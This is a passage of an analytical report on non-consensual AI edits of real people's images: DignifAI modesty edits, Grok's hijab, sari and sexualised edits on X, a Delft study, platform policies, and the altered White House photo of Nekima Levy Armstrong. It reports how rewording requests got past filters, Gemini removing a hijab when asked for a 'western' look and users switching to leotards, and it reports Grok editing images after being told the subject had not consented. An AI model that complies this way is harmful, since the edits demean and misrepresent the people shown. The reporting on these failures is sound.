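On 4chan, commenters argued that the edits did the women no harm, or that the campaign was a joke meant to provoke hysterical news coverage. At least one woman whose picture the campaign used found it funny, according to Know Your Meme. Tenbarge answered that 4chan users present themselves as trolls to appear to have no stake in what they do, but that their actions often reflect their beliefs.

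The claim of harmlessness fits badly with the manifesto. Its author wanted women to seethe, so the campaign could succeed only by upsetting somebody. This counts more against the organisers than against everyone who shared the pictures, since a person who reposted Musk in his suit may only have wanted a laugh.

### Platforms and remedies

X apparently took no action against the account. It was still posting on 21 February 2024, and Wallenborn's references list it as accessed on 7 January 2025. YouTube earned money from advertisements on some of the videos promoting the campaign. The 4chan post that Yahoo News quoted was gone by the time the report came out, but 4chan routinely deletes old threads, and users had already copied the text elsewhere.

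The women had few other remedies. Emily Poler, a New York litigator who specialises in intellectual property, told Yahoo News that lawmakers urgently needed to decide what to do about non-commercial users of AI. Under the remedy she described, a woman who owns the copyright in her photograph can find the unauthorised versions and send a takedown notice for each one. That works only if she took the picture or obtained the rights from whoever did, which is rarely true of celebrities photographed at an awards ceremony. Copyright also treats the edit as an injury to the photograph, so a friend who took the beach picture would hold the claim instead of the woman in it.

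At the time, Congress was considering the No AI FRAUD Act, a bill to protect people's likenesses from AI copies. Yalcinkaya doubted that it would help anyone except celebrities with large commercial deals, and asked what would count as harm under it.

### Modesty edits after 2024

No campaign of comparable size seems to have replaced DignifAI in 2025 or 2026, probably because people can now ask a chatbot to add or remove clothes instead of installing a model or learning Photoshop. Fugardi's *How Grok's Deepfake Technology Is Being Weaponized Against Women Online* cites an analysis by Nana Nwachukwu, a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin, of about 500 posts in which users prompted Grok. Nearly three quarters asked it to remove or add clothing without the consent of the woman or child shown. The figure combines both kinds of edit, so the share that added clothing is unknown and may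 be small.

The clearest recent parallel to DignifAI's method removed clothes instead of adding them. Julien Odoul, a member of the French parliament for the far-right National Rally, posted an altered picture of a real Muslim woman crossing a street, with her hijab and long-sleeved dress gone and her hair and arms visible. His caption was "LIBERTÉ FRANÇAISE" (French liberty). He quoted the post containing the original, so his readers could compare the two, as DignifAI's could. It is unclear which software made the edit.

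Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) reports that the Guardian then asked several chatbots to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman. ChatGPT and Grok complied. Google's Gemini first refused, saying it could not alter someone's appearance without their consent, but it removed the hijab when the reporters asked it to make the woman look more "western". Gemini's stated reason was the woman's consent, but the wording of the request evidently determined its response, because her consent had not changed between the two prompts. A user who asks for a woman to look more "dignified" may get past a filter in the same way.

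### What was left to object to

In the simplest case of a DignifAI edit, an account replies to a woman's beach photograph with a realistic copy in which she wears a long dress and has no tattoos. Every reader sees the original directly above the copy, and the edit doesn't enlarge any part of her body. The copy shows less of her body than she chose to show, and no one believes anything new about her. But the account has still publicly told her that she should have looked different.

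People comment under such photographs that the woman should dress more modestly. If an edited picture adds nothing to those comments, DignifAI is ordinary online abuse, which harassment rules already cover. The instructions to name and tag the women support that view. But the rules may not catch it, because moderators usually judge one account at a time, and each participant may have posted a single picture with a mild caption while the woman received all of them.

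Others think the picture does add something, because it uses the woman's own face to insult her. Nic Coppage's point about a woman's power to decide how much of her body people see fits edits that remove clothes better than edits that add them, since a longer skirt reveals nothing more to strangers. Adding clothes takes away her control over which version of herself people look at, and a woman who has published revealing pictures can still care about that. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* describes Laura, a sex worker who was used to posting lewd photographs but felt betrayed when she found a fake picture of herself kissing somebody famous. Her case is an imperfect comparison, because viewers could have believed the kiss was real.

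The edit that put Musk in a suit is a harder test for both views. Like the edits of the women, it was realistic, made without permission, and meant to cover him up and mock him, yet the objections were about the women. One explanation is that women constantly hear that their clothes are a moral failing and rich men do not, so the same edit insults women more. If so, the injury comes from the message, and a rule against adding clothes would prohibit the Musk edit for no good reason. If the objection is to the lack of consent, Musk had the same complaint as the women, whether or not he chose to make it.

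## Grok on X: edits of hijabs and saris, and a fix limited to revealing clothing

DignifAI's participants needed an image editor or a downloaded model, and they had to post the results themselves. In late December 2025, xAI let Grok edit pictures on X, which reduced this to one reply. A user tagged the chatbot under somebody's photograph and wrote what to change, and Grok's account posted the altered copy in the same thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a study from Delft University of Technology, lists the steps that such a picture used to require: finding a tool, uploading a photograph, generating the picture in private and posting it elsewhere. Users of the public Grok account could not make a picture without publishing it.

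Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle that by 3 January users were digitally undressing women and children on a mass scale. On 8 January (the Delft team gives 9 January), X limited the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers. The paywall applied regardless of what a picture showed or who was in it. It made users easier to trace, since paying makes it harder to stay anonymous.

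Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed the next day. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. Later that day X published the rule on revealing clothing. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports X's claim that new technical measures kept Grok's account from editing pictures of "real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for paying users. X also blocked users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear where such pictures are illegal.

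The rule had gaps even for sexual pictures. Gizmodo pointed out that X treated a user who tagged the Grok account differently from one who opened the Grok tab. The Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights organisation, cited reports that the separate Grok app and website would still remove clothing from pictures of people who had not consented.

The rule's wording is also ambiguous. It could mean that users may not edit any photograph that already shows someone in a bikini, which would have blocked much of what DignifAI did. Fontana and colleagues read it as a ban on edits that put people into revealing clothing, and the scandal that prompted the rule supports their reading. Grok should then refuse a woman who asks to see herself in a new swimsuit, but it may edit her photograph for a stranger who wants to cover her up.

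### Taking a hijab off and putting one on

WIRED reviewed 500 pictures that Grok generated between 6 and 9 January, shortly before X announced the rule. In about 5% of them, or some 25 pictures, users had made Grok remove religious or cultural clothing from women or add it. Saris and modest Islamic dress were the most common examples. With so few pictures, the true share could easily have been 3% or 7%, even if the sample was random. The figure also combines removing clothes with adding them, and sexual edits with others, so we can't work out from it how many women Grok covered up.

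Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X in California on 18 November 2026 over edits of this kind. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she alleges that several accounts replied to a photograph of her in a fur coat and hijab, and that Grok posted the pictures they asked for. She says some showed her in bikinis and lingerie, one removed her hijab along with her outfit, and others had a racial slur and a derogatory word written on her forehead. No court has ruled on these allegations.

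In her complaint, Al-Khatahtbeh argues that removing the hijab "was not incidental to the sexualization" and was aimed at her religious identity. If she is right, she suffered two injuries, and X's rule on revealing clothing addresses only one. The rule would have allowed a user to have Grok remove the hijab and leave the fur coat, because the resulting picture would show a woman in a winter coat. It would also have allowed the slur, since a word on someone's forehead is not revealing clothing.

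The Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR) used the word "unveil" for what Grok's users were doing to Muslim women, and listed it alongside harassment and sexually explicit pictures. Many women who wear a hijab wear it in front of men outside the family and take it off at home. They treat their hair as private, much as other women treat their breasts. A picture of such a woman bareheaded shows her to strangers in a way she reserves for her family.

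Another woman may have worn a headscarf only to visit a mosque, keep warm or act in a film. Removing it from her photo shows her roughly as she looks on any other day, and she might not care. The two edited pictures could look the same, so the difference is whether each woman usually wears a headscarf. Australian law accounts for this by treating a picture as intimate if it shows someone without religious attire she consistently wears in public, while the American Take It Down Act covers only nudity and sexual conduct.

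Few people think a nudified picture is harmless just because the model invented the body. Anyone who accepts that an invented nude can violate a person therefore needs a reason other than the hair being invented to dismiss an edit that removes a woman's hijab. One possible reason is that almost everybody regards nudity as private, while only some people regard hair that way. That makes the hijab case harder for a provider to recognise, but it doesn't make the injury smaller for a woman who regards her hair as private.

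Putting a hijab on someone escapes X's rule more simply, because it leaves her more covered. The edit can still suggest that a politician has secretly converted, as the doctored picture of Aung San Suu Kyi did, or mock a woman for defending Muslims. A woman who has stopped wearing the hijab against her family's wishes could find it more upsetting than a bikini edit. But the edit can also be welcome, for example to a woman choosing a scarf for a cousin's wedding. A provider that refused every such request would be treating the hijab itself as offensive, the mistake Joanne Jang described at OpenAI, and would mostly inconvenience Muslim women.

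Saris fit even less well into a rule about exposure. A sari usually leaves part of the midriff bare, so a filter that detects skin might block an edit that replaces a trouser suit with a sari and allow the reverse. But replacing a sari with a suit may insult an Indian woman whose sari is part of how she presents herself, while a woman with no connection to India may see an added sari as a costume, a joke at her expense or a compliment.

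### What Grok still produced after the fix

X's rule gave bikinis as its example, and users switched to requesting similar garments. The New York Times found in late January that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Banning leotards would block innocent pictures of gymnasts, but allowing them lets users sexualise a colleague photographed in an office.

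Nine reporters then tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), using prompts framed as realistic cases of abuse. According to a summary by Malwarebytes, a security company, Grok produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round. In 31 of those cases, the reporters had told it that the subject was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Five days later it produced such pictures for 29 of 43 prompts, even when reporters had told it that the subjects did not consent. The share of prompts that produced such pictures fell from 82% to 67%, a drop that chance could explain. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts.

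The reporters' prompts show what Grok would still do for a user who asked the chatbot itself. This does not contradict X's claim about its public account. The Irish Examiner, which carried the Reuters story, noted that the account was no longer producing the same flood of sexualised pictures.

The Reuters test also bears on non-sexual edits, because it separates knowing whether a person agreed to an edit from acting on that knowledge, two problems that providers tend to conflate. Providers can fairly say that they don't know whether the person in a photograph agreed. But the Reuters reporters told Grok in their prompts that the person had not, and Grok often made the edit anyway. Other companies' models refused, which shows that a chatbot can act on a statement about consent. Users who mean harm will rarely volunteer that information, though, so refusing in such cases would stop only the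 careless or the boastful.

Later that month Rizwan (2026), a journalist for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, reported a non-sexual example in *Grok's 'Terrorist' Test*. When users gave Grok a photograph and a vague instruction such as "remove the terrorist", it selected people to erase based on their clothing and appearance. Those erased included Muslims and dissidents.

Erasing someone is a borderline case of an identity-altering edit, because the finished picture no longer shows the person. But anyone who sees the request and the result together can tell that a machine picked out this man as the terrorist. The accusation, like DignifAI's rebukes, depends on comparing the two pictures. X's rule does not cover this edit, because it puts nobody in revealing clothing.

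### The Delft count

X refused to give Fontana and colleagues the data they requested under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers apply for data on large platforms. The researchers instead set up ten accounts, which opened the page of Grok's public replies at random times of day and each collected the latest conversations, usually about twenty at a time. From 19 February to 27 March 2026 they gathered 2,039,067 conversations containing 5.9 million posts. Grok had generated a picture in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041.

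The researchers looked for non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery (NSII), meaning sexualised pictures of real people made with AI and without their consent. A large open model, Qwen3.5, read each conversation, compared the pictures before and after, and judged whether the user had explicitly asked for such imagery and whether Grok had complied. It flagged 2,643 conversations. One researcher reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of all the conversations studied.

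In 57 of the confirmed conversations, the user wrote as if the person in the picture were themselves. Without those, the count falls to 1,469, or 2.94%. The small gap between the two figures reflects uncertainty about consent rather than a margin of error. The researchers could only guess at consent from whether a user wrote "me" or "her". They couldn't verify it in any case, even with the whole conversation, so a filter with less context and less time will not do better.

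The real uncertainty is wider because the labels depended on judgment. Three of the researchers independently labelled a sample of 200 conversations, and their agreement score was about 0.73, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They disagreed over whether a picture showed a real person, whether the original and the edit showed the same person, and whether the result was intimate. They relied on one person's judgment for the full set, to spare the others from looking at the material.

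The team used a language model to group summaries of the 1,526 conversations by type of request. A conversation could belong to several types, and the average was about three.

| Type of request | Share of NSII conversations |
|---|---|
| Making clothing more revealing | 60.4% |
| Changing to a sexualised outfit | 54.1% |
| Removing clothing or increasing nudity | 42.2% |
| Swapping in a specific costume | 28.4% |
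| Adding visual effects, props or other people | 25.5% |
| Changing the pose or camera angle | 20.2% |
| Changing the material or transparency of clothing | 14.7% |
| Enlarging parts of the body | 10.3% |
| Altering the cut of a garment | 9.9% |
| Replacing clothing with swimwear | 5.2% |
| Changing facial features or expression | 5.1% |

X's rule mentioned bikinis, but only about one in twenty of these conversations included a request for swimwear. Either users had learned to avoid the word or Grok was refusing it, and the data do not show which.

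Most of the operations in the table have non-sexual uses. For a costume swap, users typically gave Grok a photograph of a person and another of an outfit and asked it to combine them. The same method would put the woman on the beach into a Victorian gown or a full-face veil. Fontana and colleagues argue that a single edit can look innocent until one considers the person, the reference picture and the result together, and they want platforms to check the whole conversation before publishing a picture. They propose checking whether the edit sexualises a real person, so platforms would still allow the gown.

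About 86% of the conversations targeted one person, and 81% of targets looked feminine. Content creators made up 25% of targets, celebrities 24% and private individuals 23%. Makers of adult content (6%), politicians (5%) and people in none of these groups made up the rest. These labels are rough, because the model assigned the right one in only 52% of a sample the researchers checked. They suspect the true share of private individuals is higher.

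Billie Eilish and Sydney Sweeney were the most frequent named targets, with 28 conversations each, followed by Donald Trump with 20. One request in the set refers to a gothic bunny costume for Trump, which many people would call satire. A rule against sexualised clothing prohibits that kind of joke about a president as well as edits made to attack a classmate.

A small group of users did much of the harm. The 1,526 conversations came from 839 accounts, but 170 repeat users produced 56% of the cases, and nine accounts produced a fifth. These users had presumably paid, since X had by then restricted the Grok account's image tools to subscribers. Suspending them would have cut the total considerably without requiring X to define revealing clothing.

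The researchers collected all their data after X's January measures and have no comparable data from before. They can't say whether the fix reduced the share of sexualised pictures, only that such pictures kept appearing throughout the five weeks of collection.

The study doesn't count non-sexual edits separately. The other 48,515 conversations contain everything else that people asked Grok to draw, from cartoons to birthday greetings, and nobody has counted the gowns, darkened faces or added headscarves among them. Hijab removals could have been labelled intimate or not, because Fontana and colleagues left the meaning of "intimate" to whoever was labelling. They acknowledge that this may have missed culturally specific forms of intimacy. WIRED's 5% figure can't replace the missing count, because it comes from a small sample taken before the fix and includes sexual edits.

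The Delft method could produce a better number if researchers instead asked the model whether an edit changed a real person's dress, apparent ethnicity or religion. That would measure how often Grok makes identity-altering edits, but the conversations can't show how many of the people pictured would have minded.

### xAI's usage policy in late 2026

X's January rule described a technical restriction on one account, while xAI's usage policy applies to anyone who uses its service and has expanded over time. The version xAI (2025) published a year before the scandal prohibited users from violating a person's privacy or right of publicity, depicting anyone's likeness "in a pornographic manner", or misleading people about the nature and source of what they made.

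The current version took effect on 14 August 2026 under the company's new name, SpaceXSI. It keeps the general clause on privacy and publicity and adds a list of specific violations (SpaceXSI, 2026). Users may not undress or nudify real people, alter their likeness to place them in an "intimate or sexual context", deceptively impersonate a real person, or depict someone in a defamatory manner or "in a false light". A service that tracks companies' terms had already recorded the nudifying clause by 12 July (ConductAtlas, *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons*, 2026).

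That last phrase is the name of an American tort, but SpaceXSI doesn't define it. If the phrase includes the tort's requirements of publicity, serious offence and a guilty state of mind, the rule would probably cover a fake hijab on a politician, posted as genuine to stir up voters, but might not cover the gown edit posted next to the original photograph. If "false light" has only its everyday meaning, the rule covers nearly any realistic edit that misrepresents someone, including the birthday card showing the sister in a Victorian gown.

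The word "intimate" is also open to interpretation. SpaceXSI lists it separately from "sexual", so a moderator could apply the clause to the removal of a hijab from a woman who always wears one. The policy does not require that reading, and a moderator who takes "intimate" to refer only to underwear would allow the edit.

Both clauses fall under violations of a person's privacy or right of publicity. That makes them person-based in principle, because someone who agrees to an edit has usually not had her privacy violated. The list mentions neither consent nor harassment, although the policy forbids "abusive activity" in general terms. OpenAI's usage policies are therefore clearer about a man who harasses a woman with openly labelled gown pictures, while SpaceXSI's better describe what is wrong with a false picture that doesn't damage her reputation.

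SpaceXSI invites users to report violations through a menu in Grok or by email. Al-Khatahtbeh alleges that when she reported the pictures in January, X hid them from her but did not immediately take them down, so everyone else could still see them. According to her complaint, police advised her ten days later to make her account private.

Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier audit of X in which researchers reported non-consensual nude images either as non-consensual nudity or as copyright violations. Within three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as nudity, but it quickly removed those reported as copyright violations. A woman who reports a picture edited to show her in a headscarf therefore has little reason to expect X to remove it, and she probably can't file a copyright claim unless she took the original photograph.

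## Changed skin, feelings and nationality: Nekima Levy Armstrong and Olga Loiek

Eight days after X announced its rule on revealing clothing, the White House posted on X an altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer and ordained minister. The rule would have allowed the image even if Grok had made it. On 18 January 2026, Levy Armstrong had led a protest at Cities Church in St Paul, Minnesota, where a pastor was also a senior official of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains and deports immigrants. Federal agents arrested her on 22 January.

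That morning the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, posted a photograph of the arrest on X. It showed a composed Levy Armstrong walking in front of an agent with a blurred face, according to The New York Times' *White House Posts Photo Altered to Show Arrested Minnesota Protester Crying* (2026). About half an hour later the White House account posted what looked like the same photograph, except that she was sobbing and her skin looked darker. Text on the picture called her a "far-left agitator" and accused her of "orchestrating church riots". The tears are an emotion edit, and the darker skin is an ethnicity edit.

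### How reporters established the alteration

The best evidence of editing, visible without software, is that the agent is in exactly the same position in both pictures. Two separate photographs of people walking would hardly match so closely. The Guardian published a slider that let readers compare the versions and also noticed the darker skin, according to PetaPixel's *The White House Publishes Manipulated Photo of Protester Being Arrested* (2026).

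The New York Times then ran both pictures through Resemble.AI, an AI-image detection system. The system classed Noem's picture as real and found signs of manipulation on Levy Armstrong's face in the other. Such detectors make mistakes, but this result matched what anyone could see by comparing the two pictures.

Levy Armstrong's husband had also filmed the arrest. *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026) describes more than seven minutes of video in which agents handcuff her and lead her into a government vehicle. She never appears to cry. She asks an agent holding up a phone not to record her. The agent answers, "It's not going to be on Twitter," and adds, "We don't want to create a false narrative." According to Common Dreams, CNN's Daniel Dale later reported that the White House had confirmed the image was fake.

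Nobody seriously disputes the alteration, but the tool remains unknown. Google's AI tools put an invisible watermark called SynthID into the pictures they make or edit, and a checker looks for the mark. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* reported that the checker at first identified the crying picture as the work of Google's tools. The reporters ran more tests at Google's request and got inconsistent results, including one that the picture was authentic. Google told them it was looking into the mismatch but did not answer their follow-up questions. Two days after publication, The Intercept changed the article and its headline.

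Either the later check missed a watermark, or the first check found one that wasn't there. A false detection would be worse, because it would blame Google for somebody else's edit. The answer "authentic" was wrong in either case, and the checker had no basis for it. A missing SynthID mark means only that the software found no trace of Google's tools, and a picture edited in Photoshop or with another company's model has no such mark either.

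Even a reliable match would have identified only a company, not a person. But Google could then have looked into which account made the edit and whether the user had broken its policy. Without a match, no provider had a particular reason to investigate.

### What Levy Armstrong objected to

Levy Armstrong's husband told her about the picture by phone while she was in jail, and she saw it after her release the next day. In IBTimes UK's *ICE Protester Defamed by White House with AI-Generated Photo* she called it "grotesque" and said that reducing her to "some scared crying woman" was degrading. She told a Philadelphia Inquirer columnist, in *Trump officials used AI to distort a photo of an anti-ICE activist*, that the officials "needed to manufacture an image of me broken".

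Levy Armstrong stayed calm during her arrest. For an activist in handcuffs, staying calm is part of the protest because it shows supporters that the arrest has not frightened her. The edit showed her crying instead. Most people would think no less of someone for crying during an arrest, but the image was false about how she acted under pressure. It resembles the Restatement's example of a broadcaster falsely showing an airline pilot praying, which is also respectable behaviour.

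Levy Armstrong objected to the darkened skin on different grounds. She compared the edit to "Sambo" and "mammy" images, caricatures from the eras of slavery and segregation that gave Black people exaggerated features and darkened skin. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that the only reason to darken an arrested person's skin would be to reinforce prejudice against dark-skinned people. It recalled that Time magazine had caused an outcry in 1994 by darkening O.J. Simpson's face on its cover.

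EFF's inference about motive goes further than the evidence. Editing models often make changes that nobody requested, and a model asked only for tears may darken a face while redrawing it. The Times made nearly identical pictures with Google's Gemini and with Grok, but its article does not give the wording of the requests, so we can't tell whether the darker skin took a separate instruction. Someone could test this by asking each model many times for tears alone and measuring the skin tone in the results. Even if the person who typed the request darkened the skin by accident, Levy Armstrong would still have a complaint against the White House, whose staff had the original and published the darker version.

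Joanne Jang of OpenAI argued that refusing to alter a feature implies the feature is offensive. This does not address Levy Armstrong's complaint, which was that someone had exaggerated her dark skin in a picture meant to belittle her, not that dark skin is degrading. A filter triggered by dark skin would offend many people and protect nobody, but a rule based on comparing the picture with her actual appearance could cover her complaint.

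A rule based only on consent would treat Noem's picture and the White House's alike, although only the White House's is false. Levy Armstrong had asked an agent not to record her, so she presumably did not agree to Noem's post either (it is unclear whether that agent's phone took the posted photograph). But newspapers routinely print arrest photographs without permission, and the public would know less about policing if they had to ask.

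Levy Armstrong found the edited picture degrading, and it was inaccurate, but it may not have damaged her reputation. IBTimes UK's *The White House Got Caught Photoshopping Tears Onto An Activist's Face* (2026) reported that many X users rallied behind her, and one told the White House that it was making her a hero. A definition of harm that counts only lost reputation might therefore suggest that she benefited, because it leaves out both the degradation and the inaccuracy.

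### "The memes will continue"

The White House answered the criticism with a post by Kaelan Dorr, its deputy communications director: "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." A spokesperson said in an email, quoted in NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*, that the account "often posts memes to effectively communicate our message". If the crying picture was a joke, it deserves some leeway. Satirists exaggerate real people without asking them, and a provider that blocked every unflattering picture of a political opponent would block a lot of legitimate mockery.

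Viewers can recognise a picture as a joke if it shows something impossible or has a label saying that part of it is made up. Many of Trump's earlier AI posts showed something impossible. The Times mentions pictures of Trump as a king and as a fighter pilot dropping excrement on demonstrators, and PolitiFact describes a video that turned two politicians into sumo wrestlers. Viewers don't need to see an original to know that these events did not happen. An AI image of Senator Adam Schiff in handcuffs, also on PolitiFact's list, is harder to recognise as a joke because police could arrest a senator.

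The picture of Levy Armstrong crying is plausible because the arrest and the agent were real, and people do cry when they are arrested. NOTUS called the image highly realistic, noted that it had no watermark or other label, and said the change becomes apparent only beside the other version. The post did not disclose the edit either, according to *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*, a Washington Post report published by the Daily Herald. The caption announced the arrest like a press release.

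*The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*, an Associated Press report by Huamani (2026), quotes Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant who generally praised the White House's social media work. Henry said that "terminally online" people would recognise a meme at once, while their grandparents might not understand it and would ask about it "because it looks real". He presented this as a way for a post to spread. It also means that people who already know what the account usually posts will get the joke, while everyone else receives a false report of an arrest from their own government. David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, said that the edit's purpose was "much more ambiguous" than that of the cartoonish posts, and that calling it a meme was presumably a way to avoid criticism.

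Setting also affects whether an audience takes a statement as fact. In April 2026 a federal judge in Florida dismissed a defamation suit by the conservative influencer Laura Loomer against HBO and the comedian Bill Maher, who had speculated on television about a sexual relationship between Loomer and Trump. The judge held that the remarks were jokes, not statements of fact, according to Bloomberg Law's *Loomer’s Trump Defamation Suit Against HBO, Maher Dismissed* (2026). People who watch a comedian expect jokes, but the White House account posts both jokes and arrest announcements, so its followers have to work out which they are reading.

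A fair standard for a joke is whether an ordinary person who sees only the post could tell that part of it is invented, since some viewers will miss any joke. The White House could have met that standard by putting Noem's photograph next to its own or adding the word "edited", and people who wanted to laugh at Levy Armstrong could still have done so. Instead, X's users attached a Community Note, a correction that readers write and rate, stating that the image was "digitally altered". The note helped people who saw the post on X, but it would not have appeared on copies they saved and sent to friends. The White House had not removed the image by the following afternoon.

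Labelling the image as altered would not have addressed everything she said. A labelled picture of her sobbing, with darkened skin, would have deceived nobody, but it would still have been a government's caricature of a woman in its custody. In this respect, it would have resembled the DignifAI edits.

### The prosecution since January

Several lawyers expected the picture to matter in the criminal case. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer, told The Intercept that it made Levy Armstrong look "weak and scared" and that some people might read this as guilt. According to the Times, her lawyers could argue that the picture broke the rule in most federal courts against prosecutors making out-of-court remarks that could prejudice future jurors, though it was not certain to count as such a remark. They might also use it as evidence that the government had charged her out of hostility. Ron Kuby, a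 veteran civil rights lawyer, doubted that either argument would get the charges dismissed or lead to a meaningful penalty, and he was outraged by the federal prosecution rather than the picture.

So far, events have supported Kuby's view. The case has grown to 38 defendants, all of whom have pleaded not guilty. In August, Judge Laura Provinzino ordered the Justice Department to hand over a wide range of grand jury materials after lawyers for Lemon, a journalist who had covered the protest, alleged irregularities, according to Tensley and Paul's *A Federal Judge Is Examining the Justice Department's Case Against Don Lemon* (2026). By November the court had more than five dozen motions to consider, according to MPR News' *Cities Church defendants head to court to challenge charges* (2026). One alleges selective or vindictive prosecution, the kind of argument the Times had foreseen, though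 MPR News does not link the motion to the picture.

Levy Armstrong's own filing of 10 November concerns her words, not her face. According to Burris in *Prosecution of church protesters hits snag over anti-Christian allegations*, it argues that the indictment misquoted her remark about judgment in the church, a remark the pastor told the grand jury he had recognised as scripture.

Levy Armstrong does not appear to have sued anyone over the picture. Her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, called it defamation, but legal experts warned that a suit would face hurdles, according to Ground News' *Trump's use of AI images pushes new boundaries, further eroding public trust*. The next section explains those hurdles through American cases on false portrayals. NOTUS noted that no federal law covers non-consensual altered images in general.

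### Olga Loiek and "Natasha"

Two years earlier, Olga Loiek's face had appeared on Chinese social media as a Russian woman's. Loiek, a Ukrainian, was 20 and studying cognitive science at the University of Pennsylvania when she started a YouTube channel about self-empowerment in November 2023. About a month later, strangers began writing to her. According to Boing Boing (2024), one asked, "Do you speak any Mandarin?", and the exchange led her to a video on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese app similar to Instagram. In it, a woman with Loiek's face spoke fluent Chinese and praised the friendship between China and Russia.

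The fakes of Loiek were videos, which take more than retouching a photograph. Software for making such videos generates speech from a written script and animates the person's face so the lips match the words. The user can write any number of scripts without involving the person. According to an AI-written summary in OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Impersonate Ukrainian Influencer for Political Propaganda and E-commerce* (2024), the makers cloned Loiek's voice as well as her face.

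The invented woman was often called Natasha. Diviggiano's Reuters report, *In China, AI transformed Ukrainian YouTuber into a Russian*, describes her selling Russian candies and thanking China for supporting Russia. Voice of America, the American state-funded broadcaster, found that the character also wanted to marry a Chinese man. Loiek told StratNews Global that she had seen her own face in front of the Kremlin, talking about how great Russia and China were.

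Loiek found about 35 accounts using her likeness on Xiaohongshu and the video site Bilibili, according to The Financial Gazette. Some had Russian flags in their profiles. StratNews Global reported that the fake accounts had hundreds of thousands of followers. These figures do not measure how many people believed Natasha was real or bought anything from her.

In *Looking for Love in China*, an investigation for the Taiwan FactCheck Center, Li identified several white women besides Loiek whose images had been used this way, including an American law professor. Li attributes the videos to sexist fantasies about Russian women and to a long-standing Chinese propaganda strategy of showing foreigners who praise the country. That explains why the videos would appeal to their audience, but it doesn't establish that a government ordered them. Someone who only wanted to sell candy could have chosen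 the same script, because patriotic viewers are good customers.

By Loiek's account, the tool came from HeyGen, which makes software for AI-generated video presenters. A follower found the first fake, and Loiek searched for the others herself. *Ukrainian woman gets deepfaked to find Chinese husbands, sell Russian goods* (Ke, 2024) reported that she published a video exposing the clones in late January 2024. HeyGen responded after her fiancé tweeted about the accounts. Nobody seems to have publicly identified or penalised the people who ran them.

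Loiek told Business Insider she felt violated because "these were things I would never, never say in my life". Russia had been waging a full-scale war on Loiek's country for nearly two years when Natasha began thanking China for its support.

### A changed face and a borrowed face

The table sets the two cases side by side.

| | Levy Armstrong, 2026 | Loiek, from late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who published the fake | The White House, from its official account | Anonymous holders of about 35 accounts |
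| What was accurate | Her name, the arrest and the agent beside her | Her face |
| What was false | Her feelings and the shade of her skin | Her name, nationality, language, opinions and marriage plans |
| How a viewer could find out | By seeing Noem's original | By knowing who she was |
| Money | No sale; possible political advantage | Sales of Russian goods |
| Who noticed first | Reporters and X users, the same day | Her own followers, after about a month |

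Comparing Levy Armstrong's face in the two images reveals the White House's edit. A similar comparison would have found little in Loiek's case because the face was supposed to look like hers. A flag, a backdrop, a name and a script gave her a false nationality. Someone checking the video would have needed to know that Loiek was Ukrainian, which they could not have learned from her features or the quality of the footage.

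The White House's picture could easily have given viewers a false belief about Nekima Levy Armstrong. The Chinese videos could also easily have convinced viewers that Natasha existed, but those viewers probably formed no belief about Olga Loiek, whose name the accounts did not use. People who knew Loiek were harder to fool, and she says those who wrote to her suspected that someone was stealing her identity.

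A rule based on whether the public now believes something false about the person shown fits Levy Armstrong's case well and Loiek's badly, although Loiek lost more control over her likeness. A ban on impersonation has a similar gap, because the people using Loiek's face were pretending to be someone else.

Loiek's complaint would also hold if the accounts had presented her as a Ukrainian who sold Ukrainian honey and asked viewers to support Ukraine. The videos might then have expressed roughly what she thinks, but strangers would still have been earning money with her face and deciding what she appeared to say. That would violate her authority interest with little falsehood involved. Levy Armstrong's case depends on the falsehood, because a free press needs to be able to print the accurate photograph of her arrest, even though it was also published against her wishes.

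Whether an edit was made for money separates the cases less clearly. A rule limited to commercial use would protect Loiek from the candy advertisements but would not help Levy Armstrong. It might not cover every Natasha video either, if some only praised China to attract followers.

### Which provider rules applied

Nobody knows which tool the White House used, so it is unclear which company's rules the edit broke. The rules for the most likely tools covered it to different degrees. OpenAI's 2025 consent rule for edited photographs covers the edit exactly. Google's bans on harassment and insults also apply, but its ban on deceptive impersonation fits poorly because the White House posted under its own name.

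The tools did not enforce these rules when reporters tried them. Gemini and Grok made the edit for the Times. Gizmodo got it from Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, while Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude refused, according to Particle.news' *White House Defends AI-Altered Photo of Activist, Raising Misinformation and Accountability Fears*. Copilot's refusal shows that a mainstream product can turn down this request. Claude's is weaker evidence because Claude is mainly a text assistant and might not have managed a realistic edit anyway.

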